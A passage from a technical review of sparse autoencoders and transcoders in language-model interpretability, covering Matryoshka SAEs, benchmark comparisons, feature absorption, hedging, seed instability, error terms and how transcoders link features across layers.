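Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the loss and can use any of these rules to choose active features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points, m₁ < m₂ < … < n. The first m₁ features have to reconstruct x without help from the rest, and so do the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary:

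loss = sum over each cut-off m of ‖x − (c + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ)‖²

Matryoshka SAEs are meant to keep general features intact in a wide dictionary. They mainly target absorption, in which a general feature stops firing on inputs that a narrower feature covers. Suppose the first group contains a feature for punctuation and a later group contains one for commas. Suppose also that a comma's activation vector is the sum of a punctuation direction and a comma direction, which are orthogonal and each have length 1. In an ordinary SAE, the comma feature could represent both directions by itself, so one fewer feature would be active. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first group's own reconstruction would then have a squared error of 2 on every comma. If the punctuation feature fires, that error falls to 1.

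Early features have to be useful in every reconstruction, which makes the full reconstruction slightly worse. Computing several reconstructions also makes training somewhat slower. Nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will reappear in another training run or at another L0, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

### Comparisons at matched L0

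The method papers mostly compare rules by how well the SAEs reconstruct at the same L0, and their results do not fully agree. In *Jumping Ahead*, JumpReLU matched or beat TopK and beat Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on 8 billion tokens. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda found that BatchTopK beat both TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower squared error than JumpReLU at all three values of k, but it damaged next-token predictions less only at the lowest value, k = 16. They also object that some earlier comparisons paired JumpReLU SAEs with SAEs that had quite different L0s, because the L0 of a JumpReLU SAE is hard to set exactly.

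The broadest comparison comes from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*. They trained over 200 SAEs on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, with 4,000 to 65,000 features and L0 from 20 to 1,000. The SAEs covered seven training methods: ReLU with an L1 penalty, the five alternatives above, and P-annealing, which changes the form of the penalty during training. The researchers scored them on eight tests. One was loss recovered, and another had a language model describe features and predict when they would fire. The other six used concepts known in advance:

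- Sparse probing tests whether one feature, or a handful, can identify a labelled concept such as sentiment.
- The absorption test looks for first-letter features ("starts with S") that fail on some words because other features have taken over.
- RAVEL uses features to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that related facts stay the same.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) deletes features to remove an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions.
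- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features tied to one category and checks that classifiers for other categories still work.
- The unlearning test suppresses features related to biology and checks that the model loses that knowledge and little else.

In SAEBench, the ranking by loss recovered at L0 below 100 was, from best to worst, BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. At L0 between 100 and 500, the differences mostly disappeared, though P-annealing and ReLU still trailed. TopK ranked ahead of JumpReLU, the reverse of the result in *Jumping Ahead*. The two studies used different language models and dictionary widths, and SAEBench trained on only 500 million tokens, so it is hard to say which of these differences matters.

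The other tests gave a different order. Matryoshka SAEs, which a researcher choosing by reconstruction alone would have rejected, did best on five of the eight at L0 between about 40 and 200: sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Most methods got worse at separating concepts as their dictionaries grew, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. Even the ReLU SAEs had the best scores on one measure, single-feature probing at L0 above 200.

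There are reasons to discount Matryoshka's lead somewhat. It often vanished at L0 above 200, and its advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and Neel Nanda also worked on both SAEBench and Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin (2026) audited six of the tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found problems. In a synthetic setting, the correct dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. TPP scores fell as training went on whenever the test deleted 50 or more features. Chanin, who also co-authored SAEBench, recommends using neither test. Without them, Matryoshka still leads on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

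The benchmark is much less useful for comparing small design choices. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measurements reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other measurements, a different variant scored best for each starting point.

Several of these rules remain in use. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on features that last over several tokens, and *VFUSE* (2026), on features linked to virulence in proteins, both use BatchTopK during training and a fixed threshold afterward. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) uses TopK. The original Gemma Scope dictionaries, which many researchers still study, use JumpReLU.

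### Choosing L0

Researchers must still decide how many features should be active. Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0, the average number of features active per token, often made features easier to interpret, while a higher L0 improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. RAVEL and TPP scores were best at an L0 above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

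Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 is not a matter of preference, because the wrong value gives the wrong features. Suppose French and poetry have directions at right angles, each of length 1, and that some tokens contain French alone and others contain both. If only one feature may fire per token, an SAE with one feature for each concept has a squared error of 1 whenever both are present. An SAE with one feature for French and another for French poetry has no error, but it has no feature for poetry. If two features may fire, the SAE with one feature for each concept also reconstructs every token perfectly.

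Setting L0 too high also mixes concepts, according to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. They propose a measure for finding the right L0 and conclude that most commonly used SAEs set it too low. In toy models, the measure gave the correct value. In language models, where the correct value is unknown, it matched the L0 at which sparse probing worked best. This match is decent evidence for the measure, since Chanin's later audit found a version of sparse probing to be the most reliable of the tests. The audit also suggests that a high L0 makes features fire on the wrong inputs. In its synthetic data, they did so increasingly as L0 rose, even though the learned directions stayed close to the true ones.

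An average can also hide large differences between tokens and between features. Lamsiyah and colleagues review several newer rules meant to allocate activity better. AdaptiveK estimates how complex each input is and sets the number of active features to match. Top-AFA calculates the number for each input from an approximation that treats the directions as nearly at right angles. Group Bias Adaptation instead controls how often features fire by setting a different target frequency for each group of features. In a synthetic test, it recovered every planted feature when its targets covered the true range of frequencies, but only 3.9% when they did not. In the same experiment, TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when k rose from 20 to 50.

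## Where learned features and concepts come apart

The loss that trains an SAE does not measure whether its features match the model's own concepts, so Lamsiyah and colleagues treat recovering those concepts as a separate goal that needs its own evidence. Sometimes an SAE gets a lower loss because its features differ from the concepts.

Shi and colleagues review an extreme case from Makelov and colleagues, in which the data are points clustered around two centres in 100 dimensions. A dictionary that reflected how the data were generated would have two features. But a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower loss than the best two-feature dictionary at every penalty weight tested up to about 7.

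Squared error can also make an SAE devote features to directions that the model hardly uses. Shi and colleagues cite an example from Braun and colleagues, who found that at one site in a model, the direction with the most variation had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. An ordinary SAE devoted 593 features to that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output devoted two.

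### Splitting

In a narrow dictionary, one feature may fire on every word that starts with L. A wider dictionary may have one feature for capital L and another for lower-case l, which is called feature splitting. The extra features let the SAE match each case more closely while still using one feature at a time, so the error falls and L0 does not rise.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this pair in a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma-2-2B. To detect splits, they trained a classifier to recognise a word's first letter from one feature, then from two, and so on. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of firings that are right) with recall (the share of true cases caught) and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. For L, adding a second feature raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further feature added less than 0.01. For N, one feature did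 about as well as several. Splits were more common in dictionaries with a lower L0.

The L split does little harm, because a researcher can find both features and treat them as one. A case in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more troublesome. Researchers at Anthropic wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a general "say 'during'" feature would be. Every feature they checked, in a cross-layer transcoder that imitates the model's MLP layers, was active on only some of the prompts, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. Each feature may track something real, such as a kind of context in which "during" comes up, but explaining why the model produced "during" requires the general concept, which has no feature in the dictionary.

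The researchers worked around this by grouping related features by hand, which is slow and probably loses information. The features in a smaller dictionary would be more general, but they would capture less of the model's computation.

The narrower features may not correspond to anything in the model. The random dictionary above shows that extra features can lower the loss without finding any new structure. Makelov and colleagues also found that a two-valued fact about the position of names in a sentence was spread across at least ten features of a GPT-2 dictionary, which fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no apparent theme. Shi and colleagues could not find a study showing that such features do different jobs.

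Features in a wide dictionary can also be compounds. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary. This SAE had only 2,304 features and used about four per vector, yet it explained 55% of the variance among the vectors. In a similar experiment, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Narrow dictionaries also miss features. When they moved features with no close counterpart from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, the squared error fell by about 10%. So there may be no width at which each feature is a basic unit of the model.

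### Absorption

Absorption, the main target of Matryoshka SAEs, is a worse form of splitting because it leaves gaps in a general feature. Suppose one direction, s, stands for "starts with S" and another, k, stands for "snake". They have length 1 and lie at right angles. The activation vector for "snake" is then s + k, and for any other S-word it contains s without k. An SAE can represent these words in two ways:

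| | Decoder vectors | Activations on another S-word | Activations on "snake" | Penalty on "snake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | s and k | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| Absorption | s and (s + k)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41λ |

With or without absorption, the SAE reconstructs every word perfectly, but absorption uses one active feature for "snake" instead of two. The encoder vector of the "starts with S" feature becomes s − k, whose dot product with the activation for "snake", s + k, is zero, so the feature doesn't activate on "snake". Reconstruction stays perfect because "snake" always starts with S. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty to reduce, but absorption leaves room for another active feature.

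Chanin and colleagues proved a version of this for a range of solutions between no absorption (δ = 0) and full absorption (δ = 1). If p is the share of tokens that are "snake" and q the share that are other S-words, the reconstruction stays perfect throughout and the average penalty is

λ[p(2 − δ) + q]

which falls steadily as δ rises. (Their proof lets decoder vectors grow longer, so full absorption halves the penalty on "snake".) Shi and colleagues caution that the proof covers one family of solutions and does not show that the best possible SAE absorbs. Still, training did find such solutions in small artificial tests. An SAE recovered all four planted concepts when they occurred independently, but it learned absorption when one concept occurred only together with another. A BatchTopK SAE did the same on a slightly larger problem.

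Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general concept varied, its feature fired at about 0.2 instead of the correct 1, and did not fire at all when the concept was somewhat weaker.

In Gemma-2-2B, a "starts with S" feature at layer 3 has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most S-words but not on "short", although the model can name that word's first letter. A feature for the word "short" fires instead. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) of only 0.12 with the direction a probe uses to detect an initial S. That is about a fifth of the "starts with S" feature's similarity, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

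To check that the model used this information, Chanin and colleagues set features to zero one at a time and measured the score for the letter S relative to the average of the other letters. Setting the "short" feature to zero lowered this relative score by more than 6, while no other feature changed it by as much as 0.5. When they removed the S direction from the "short" feature first, setting the feature to zero no longer had this effect.

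The absorption rate is the share of words the probe classifies correctly for which all the letter's main features are inactive and one other feature clearly encodes the letter. Average rates reached about 0.35, according to Shi and colleagues, and rose with wider dictionaries and lower L0. Every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested showed some absorption, including ones they trained on two other language models. They think the measure undercounts, because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several features encode the letter together. But it depends on three thresholds they set by hand, and they give no estimate of false positives. It also covers only spelling and stops working after layer 17, because attention has by then moved the letter information to another token. I would treat 0.35 as a rough figure for one task.

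Because of absorption, a concept can be present even when its feature doesn't fire. This is a serious problem for using features to detect something like deception, since the missed cases look arbitrary and the feature's strongest examples don't reveal them. Adjusting L0 does not solve it. Letter features missed many cases in low-L0 dictionaries and fired on many wrong ones in high-L0 dictionaries, and none matched the probe. Matryoshka training reduces absorption but makes a different error worse.

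### Hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe what happens when a dictionary has too few features for the concepts in the data. Take the punctuation and comma directions from the Matryoshka example, and suppose that 30% of inputs are punctuation other than commas and 10% are commas, which contain both directions. The SAE has one feature. If its direction points exactly at punctuation, it has no error on the other marks and an error of 1 on every comma, or 0.1 on average. If the direction tilts towards "comma" by an angle θ, the average error is

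0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The loss is lowest, at 0.07, when the angle is about 17 degrees. Minimising the loss therefore mixes some of the comma feature into the punctuation feature, an effect called hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty does not remove hedging, because the punctuation feature fires on the same inputs with or without the mixing.

Hedging requires only that two concepts be correlated, whereas absorption requires one to imply the other, or nearly so. If the concepts are negatively correlated, the feature for one includes a negative component of the other. If they are positively correlated but can each occur alone, a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented hedging in the artificial tests, because mixing the concepts made the feature fire more often.

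Measuring this in a language model is harder, because nobody knows the true directions. Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and trained it further. They also trained an unextended copy on the same text. If hedging had affected the old features, they should lose whatever the new features now represent. The researchers measured how far the old decoder vectors had moved along the new ones, minus the movement expected by chance. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging fell as the dictionary got wider. It was much worse at 4,096 features or fewer, and was still above zero at 65,536, the widest they tested. In one case they added a single feature, which fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most along the new feature's direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

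Narrowing a dictionary reduces absorption but increases hedging, and widening it does the opposite, so no width avoids both. The small inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE act as narrow dictionaries, so they hedge. Chanin and colleagues suggest giving the inner groups less weight in the loss, because the two errors push a general feature's encoder in opposite directions and can partly cancel. In an artificial test with one general concept and three narrower ones, an inner weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, making each group's weight about 0.75 times that of the next larger group gave better results than both standard and Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing, splitting and TPP. TPP is one of two tests that Chanin later advised against. The researchers do not expect one set of weights to fix the problem for every concept.

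Shi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a language model may itself merge correlated concepts. A merged feature would then describe the model correctly, even though it doesn't match our list of concepts. We know which directions the SAE should find in an artificial test, but in a language model we can't tell from a merged feature alone whether the SAE or the model merged the concepts.

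### Features that fire on many tokens

Some features fire on more than 10% of tokens, even though the method is designed to make features fire rarely. The removal experiment by Sun and colleagues, described in the background section, suggested that these dense features are not a training artifact. Dense features still appeared when the researchers removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features instead of the dense ones, and longer training did not reduce their number.

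Most dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder vectors. A feature's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features for a quantity that varies in both directions. Counting the two features in a pair as separate concepts would therefore be a mistake.

Dense features do different things in different layers. Early ones mostly track position in the text and types of word. Near the output of Gemma-2-2B, about a fifth of them raise or lower the scores of next tokens that start with a particular letter. Another pair there closely tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. Removing the direction they represent made the model's predictions more certain, but the effect was much smaller when the researchers froze the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream. This suggests that the model uses the direction to adjust its confidence through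 that step.

In the middle layers, Sun and colleagues found pairs of opposite features whose meanings seem to change from text to text. In one text, one feature of a pair fired on facts about a casino and its opposite fired on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features fired on healthcare and on a press conference. Strengthening either feature often pushed the model's continuation towards the topic that feature fired on in that text. A language model judging which feature a continuation matched was unsure in 4% of cases when shown examples from the same text, and in 71% when shown examples from other texts. The features might have a fixed meaning too abstract for the judge to recognise, but if they don't, no single label for them could be right.

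Sun and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to penalize dense features in the loss just to get rid of them, as some researchers have done. I think the removal experiment supports them, at least for many of these features. But they explained fewer than half of the dense features they found, and suspect some are noisy mixtures of sparse concepts. Because dense features are often active together, a group of them may also cover the right part of activation space even if no single feature matches a quantity the model uses.

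### Concepts that need a plane or a curve

Some concepts do not fit on a single direction. Engels and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found circles for months and years as well as the weekdays mentioned earlier. If the seven days lie evenly around a circle, an SAE could describe the circle's plane with two pairs of opposite features, but most days would then need two active features. With one feature per day, the SAE can reconstruct each day perfectly using a single active feature, so training for sparsity favours seven features called "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on. These labels would be accurate, but the dictionary would not show that the days form a cycle, which a model could use to work out which day comes three days after Saturday.

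Quantities with many possible values cause more trouble. Gurnee and colleagues report that a model given a counting task represents the character count as a position along a curve. If the curve were a circle, with n features spaced evenly around it and one active at a time, the SAE would fail to reconstruct at most sin²(180°/n) of the squared length, which is 19% for 7 features and 1.3% for 28. Adding features always reduces this error, so a wider dictionary cuts the curve into smaller pieces. This resembles feature splitting, but the model has no narrower concepts for the SAE to find.

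The circular arrangement of days counts against the assumption that each concept has one direction. It is still compatible with the view that models store concepts linearly, as Shi and colleagues point out, because the circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. Lamsiyah and colleagues review newer methods for finding subspaces or curved surfaces, which would suit these cases better. With an ordinary SAE, researchers have to notice for themselves that several features belong together.

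### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If SAE features were the model's own concepts, training again from different random weights should give roughly the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on three language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. In SAEs with 131,000 features trained on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared across random seeds. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, although TopK SAEs usually reconstruct activations better. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

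Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) gave a partial reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. In artificial data, SAEs trained with different seeds could find the same small subspace but divide it into different features, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane equally well. On this account, SAEs discover the subspace, but the individual features they use to describe it depend on the seed.

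Agreement between seeds also needs a baseline. Among 131,000 random directions in a 512-dimensional space, the one closest to any given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.19 with it, so two unrelated dictionaries would appear to agree a little. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore compares trained SAEs with random dictionaries. In runs with little compute, reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving while the similarity between seeds was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training made decoder vectors from different seeds more similar, but agreement about when features fire and what they do lagged behind.

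Even a feature that appears with every seed may not match a concept. Training favors absorption in every run, so a "starts with S" feature could appear each time but fail to fire on some words that start with S. Paulo and Belrose's reading seems right to me for a dictionary as a whole, but the features that recur across seeds are more likely than the rest to reflect something in the model.

### What the error term contains

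Some information is not captured by any feature and stays in the error term. Engels and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, tried to predict each error vector from the original activation vector with a linear formula. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the dictionary. The squared length of the error was more predictable, at 0.70 to 0.95. Much of the error is therefore not random noise.

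The predictable part of the error was smaller in wider dictionaries, as would be expected if it contained concepts that narrow dictionaries had not learned. The unpredictable part stayed about the same size. Engels and colleagues suggest that some of the error comes from the SAE itself and some from dense information that a sparse dictionary cannot represent. Large dictionaries mostly had high error on the same tokens as small ones.

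For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted this formula for the fraction of variance unexplained, where n is the number of features:

0.186 + 2.708 × n^−0.317

By this formula, widening the dictionary from 16,000 to a million features reduces the unexplained share from about 31% to 22%, and no width gets it below 18.6%. That limit is an extrapolation, like the similar one for GPT-4, and another method might not have the same limit.

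The share of variance left in an SAE's error term is a poor guide to its importance. Gurnee and colleagues took vectors for individual concepts and isolated a component built from 16 directions, chosen for their influence on which words the model produces. This component typically held only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's component put the other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest of the vector. The experiment did not measure SAE errors, but it shows that a component with little of the variance can have a large effect on the model's answers.

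In a more direct but preliminary experiment, Gemma-2-2B had to choose a plural verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Researchers replaced the error terms at the last token, in all but the final two layers, with their averages over many sentences. The model kept only 13% of its preference for the correct verb form, relative to a baseline with no information about the particular sentence. Restoring the 25 most important features at layers 18 and 19 to their original values raised the preference to roughly 80%. Computing those later features seems to depend on information in the earlier error terms.

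When the researchers inserted error terms from a sentence that called for the other verb form, the model shifted towards that form. This suggests that the errors carried information about the subject, and that replacing them did more than disrupt the model with unnatural activations. It is still unclear whether the dictionaries missed whole concepts or whether the error terms held partial versions of a concept that several layers build up together.

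## How a transcoder imitates an MLP layer

One SAE may find a Polish-surname feature in the residual stream before an MLP layer, and another may find a citation feature in the layer's output, but neither shows how the layer computes the second feature from the first. That computation passes through thousands of neurons (3,072 per MLP layer in the smallest GPT-2), each of which applies a nonlinear function, and a typical SAE feature combines many of these neurons.

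Because of these nonlinear functions, the effect of one feature on another depends on everything else in the text. Suppose the surname feature adds 2 to the input of a neuron with a bias of −1. If nothing else reaches the neuron, the feature raises its output from 0 to 1. If something else adds 1, the feature raises it from 0 to 2. If something else adds −2, the output stays at 0 with or without the feature. With thousands of such neurons, no single number describes how strongly the surname feature affects the citation feature.

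Researchers can measure the effect on one prompt by changing the first feature and watching the second. But as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), this measurement does not show whether an English surname would have done the same, or whether the surname feature sometimes fires without any effect. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general answer but hides what mattered on any one prompt. The paper's solution is the transcoder, a sparse imitation of the MLP layer whose connections stay the same on every prompt. Others had suggested the idea but had not explored it in detail.

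### The same network with a different target

Let x be the vector that enters an MLP layer and MLP(x) the vector that comes out. A transcoder with n features computes

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

ŷ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

and training minimises

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

These are the formulas of an SAE trained on x, except that the target in the loss is now MLP(x) instead of x. Most comparisons use SAEs trained on MLP outputs, so there are three cases to keep apart:

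| | Reads | Has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the MLP input | x | x |
| SAE on the MLP output | MLP(x) | MLP(x) |
| Transcoder | x | MLP(x) |

An SAE reconstructs its own input from a sparse code, while a transcoder uses a sparse code to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which describes what in the layer's input makes the feature fire, and a decoder vector, which describes what the layer then adds to the residual stream. The two vectors describe different things, so they need not be parallel, although they often are in an SAE.

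A transcoder is itself an MLP layer, but wider and much sparser. For the smallest GPT-2, Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders with 24,576 features to imitate MLP layers with 3,072 neurons. Training each transcoder took between half an hour and three and a half hours on a single GPU, depending on the language model. The researchers used the L1 penalty shown above, but later transcoders also use TopK and JumpReLU.

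### An activation times a fixed number

The main gain comes from linking the transcoders of two layers. Take feature j in an early layer and feature i in a later one. Before its ReLU, feature i has the value eᵢ · x + bᵢ, where x is now the vector that enters the later MLP layer. That vector is the sum of everything the earlier parts of the model wrote, and a dot product with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products. Each earlier part therefore makes its own contribution. If the early transcoder is accurate, its output can replace the early MLP layer's output, and the layer's contribution (leaving out the constant c) becomes

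eᵢ · (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …) = f₁(d₁ · eᵢ) + f₂(d₂ · eᵢ) + …

So the contribution of feature j to feature i is

fⱼ × (dⱼ · eᵢ)

The earlier feature's contribution to the later feature is its activation, which varies with the prompt, multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector, which depends only on the trained weights. If the dot product is 0.3, an activation of 4 contributes 1.2 and an activation of 1 contributes 0.3. If the later feature has a bias of −1 and receives no other input, it fires at 0.2 when the earlier activation is 4 and stays at zero when it is 1.

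A researcher can compute the second factor for any pair of features without running the model. For example, comparing two dot products shows whether a feature for English surnames would drive a later feature the way one for Polish surnames does. The nonlinearity still determines whether each feature fires, but it no longer sits between one feature and the next.

One complication for the split is that the model rescales the residual stream before each MLP layer by an amount that varies with the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this amount as a constant measured on the prompt at hand. It scales every contribution to a feature at a given token equally, so it doesn't change which contributions are largest. The formula also covers only feature j's direct effect on feature i and omits any effect through the layers in between. A large dot product also means little if the two features are never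 relevant to the same text.

### Connections through attention

The formula so far links features at the same token. Links between tokens run through attention, which consists of several units called heads that work independently. A head multiplies an earlier token's vector by a fixed matrix M, and adds the result to the current token's vector with a weight a that depends on the prompt. Feature j at the earlier token then contributes

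a × fⱼ × (Mdⱼ · eᵢ)

to feature i at the current token. Two factors now vary with the prompt, and the third is still fixed. With an attention weight of 0.5, an activation of 4 and a fixed factor of 0.3, the contribution is 0.6.

The weight a comes from a nonlinear computation on the vectors of both tokens, and Dunefsky and colleagues take it as given. Their method can therefore show what a head copied from an earlier token, but not why the head attended to that token.

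Starting from one feature, a researcher can find what contributes most to it, then what contributes most to each of those contributors, and so on back to the input. Researchers still use this method, with one transcoder per layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies it to Qwen3 models, using transcoders with 163,840 features each.

### Reading a feature from the vocabulary

The tokens in the model's vocabulary have fixed connections to features too. The dot product of a token's starting vector with eᵢ gives the token's direct effect on feature i. Sorting GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens by this number often produces a readable list. For one feature in the first layer, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues concluded, without using example texts, that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames. That label is probably too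 narrow, since "oglu" is a Turkish ending and "chenko" a Ukrainian one. The decoder vector similarly shows which next tokens a feature promotes.

They also tried these readings blind. They picked a random feature in the ninth of GPT-2's twelve layers, chose a text on which it fired strongly, and traced which features contributed to its activation without looking at the text. The contributing features at the current token had vocabulary lists that pointed to a semicolon. Features for years such as 1973, for surnames, and for an opening parenthesis contributed through attention. The surname feature had strong fixed connections from two first-layer features, one for Eastern European names and one for English names, so either kind of name could activate it. The researchers guessed that the original feature fires on semicolons inside citations. The hidden text contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".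 The test was only partly blind, because active first-layer features nearly reveal the tokens. The researchers did not use that information in six other case studies.

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) automated this procedure. For each feature, they collected the tokens with unusually large dot products and added the tokens already linked to strongly connected earlier features. They then ran the model on each candidate and kept only the tokens that activated the feature. This gave a confirmed description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B.

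Many of the remaining features depend on context, so no list of tokens can describe them. In Gemma and Llama, the share of readable features was lowest in the middle layers. The features that failed also had poor descriptions when these were written from example texts, so they may be harder to describe by any method. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also warn that fixed connections are noisy. A decoder vector and an encoder vector rarely have a dot product of exactly zero, even if their features are unrelated, so the procedure uses only outliers and checks them on the model.

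### Comparisons with SAEs at one layer

To test how accurately transcoders imitate MLP layers, Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on the smallest GPT-2 and on Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They inserted each into one layer and measured how much the next-token loss rose. At the same L0, transcoders matched or outperformed SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. The comparison may have favored transcoders, because the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both.

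A human rater also judged 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, in shuffled order and without knowing which were which. The rater found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of those, 16 SAE features but only 6 transcoder features responded to a particular token regardless of context. On this early evidence, from small models and 60 million tokens of training text, transcoders made the layer's computation readable with no visible drawback.

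There is still a reason to expect a cost. If 32 features are active, a small change in x can change the transcoder's output along at most 32 directions, unless it also changes which features are active. A real MLP layer, with far more neurons active, can respond along many more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a direct linear path from input to output:

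ŷ = c + Sx + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

In this skip transcoder, the matrix S can represent the roughly linear part of the layer's behaviour, which leaves the features to represent the rest. An earlier feature's output can pass through S and contribute fⱼ × (Sdⱼ · eᵢ) to a later feature. This contribution still splits into two factors, of which only fⱼ depends on the prompt. But S is not sparse and has no features to name. For Pythia-160M it contains about 590,000 numbers, and Paulo and colleagues left interpreting them to future work.

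They compared SAEs on MLP outputs with both kinds of transcoder, using TopK to keep 32 features active per token. To score the features, they had a language model write a description of each one and then use that description to decide which texts activate it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last three columns show how much next-token loss rose when they spliced each network into the model.

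| Language model | Accuracy: SAE | Accuracy: transcoder | Accuracy: skip transcoder | Loss rise: SAE | Loss rise: transcoder | Loss rise: skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7% | – | 83.8% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | – | 79.4% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | – | 79.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

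The plain transcoder's features were easier to describe than the SAE's, but it did more damage to predictions. The skip transcoder beat the SAE on both measures in every model, so *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) adopted skip transcoders. The size of the plain transcoder's disadvantage is uncertain. With 64 active features instead of 32, the increase in loss it caused grew to 1.46%, while the SAE's fell to 0.79%. Extra features should help, so something may have gone wrong in training.

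Description accuracy differed by four to eleven points here, although the human rater had found almost no difference. The encoders' inputs may explain part of this discrepancy. Because a feature's encoder determines when it fires, Dunefsky and colleagues had chosen an SAE on MLP inputs for their blind rating, so both of their networks took x as input. The SAEs of Paulo and colleagues took MLP(x). If an MLP layer's input is easier to describe than its output, some of the transcoders' advantage comes from encoding the input and not from the training target. Neither study separates these two effects. The results of Paulo and colleagues support their recommendation of skip transcoders over SAEs trained on MLP outputs, but this recommendation is narrower than the claim in their title.

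In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) compared the fidelity of transcoders and SAEs in FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that processes text and image tokens in separate streams. They trained three transcoders and three SAEs for each of six configurations (an early, a middle and a late layer in each stream). Architecture and training were identical, except that the SAEs read the MLP output and the transcoders read the MLP input. At matched L0, the transcoders' error was about the same or modestly lower in all six configurations. These transcoders had no skip path, so the extra damage seen in Pythia-160M is not a general rule.

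FLUX refines an image over several steps, and Mazur and colleagues had to supply the current step to both their sparse autoencoders and their transcoders. Without this information, the transcoders for the text stream had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. The MLP layer gets information about the step only through its input x. A transcoder may therefore need this extra information to imitate a layer whose inputs change in character during a run.

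### A layer with known answers

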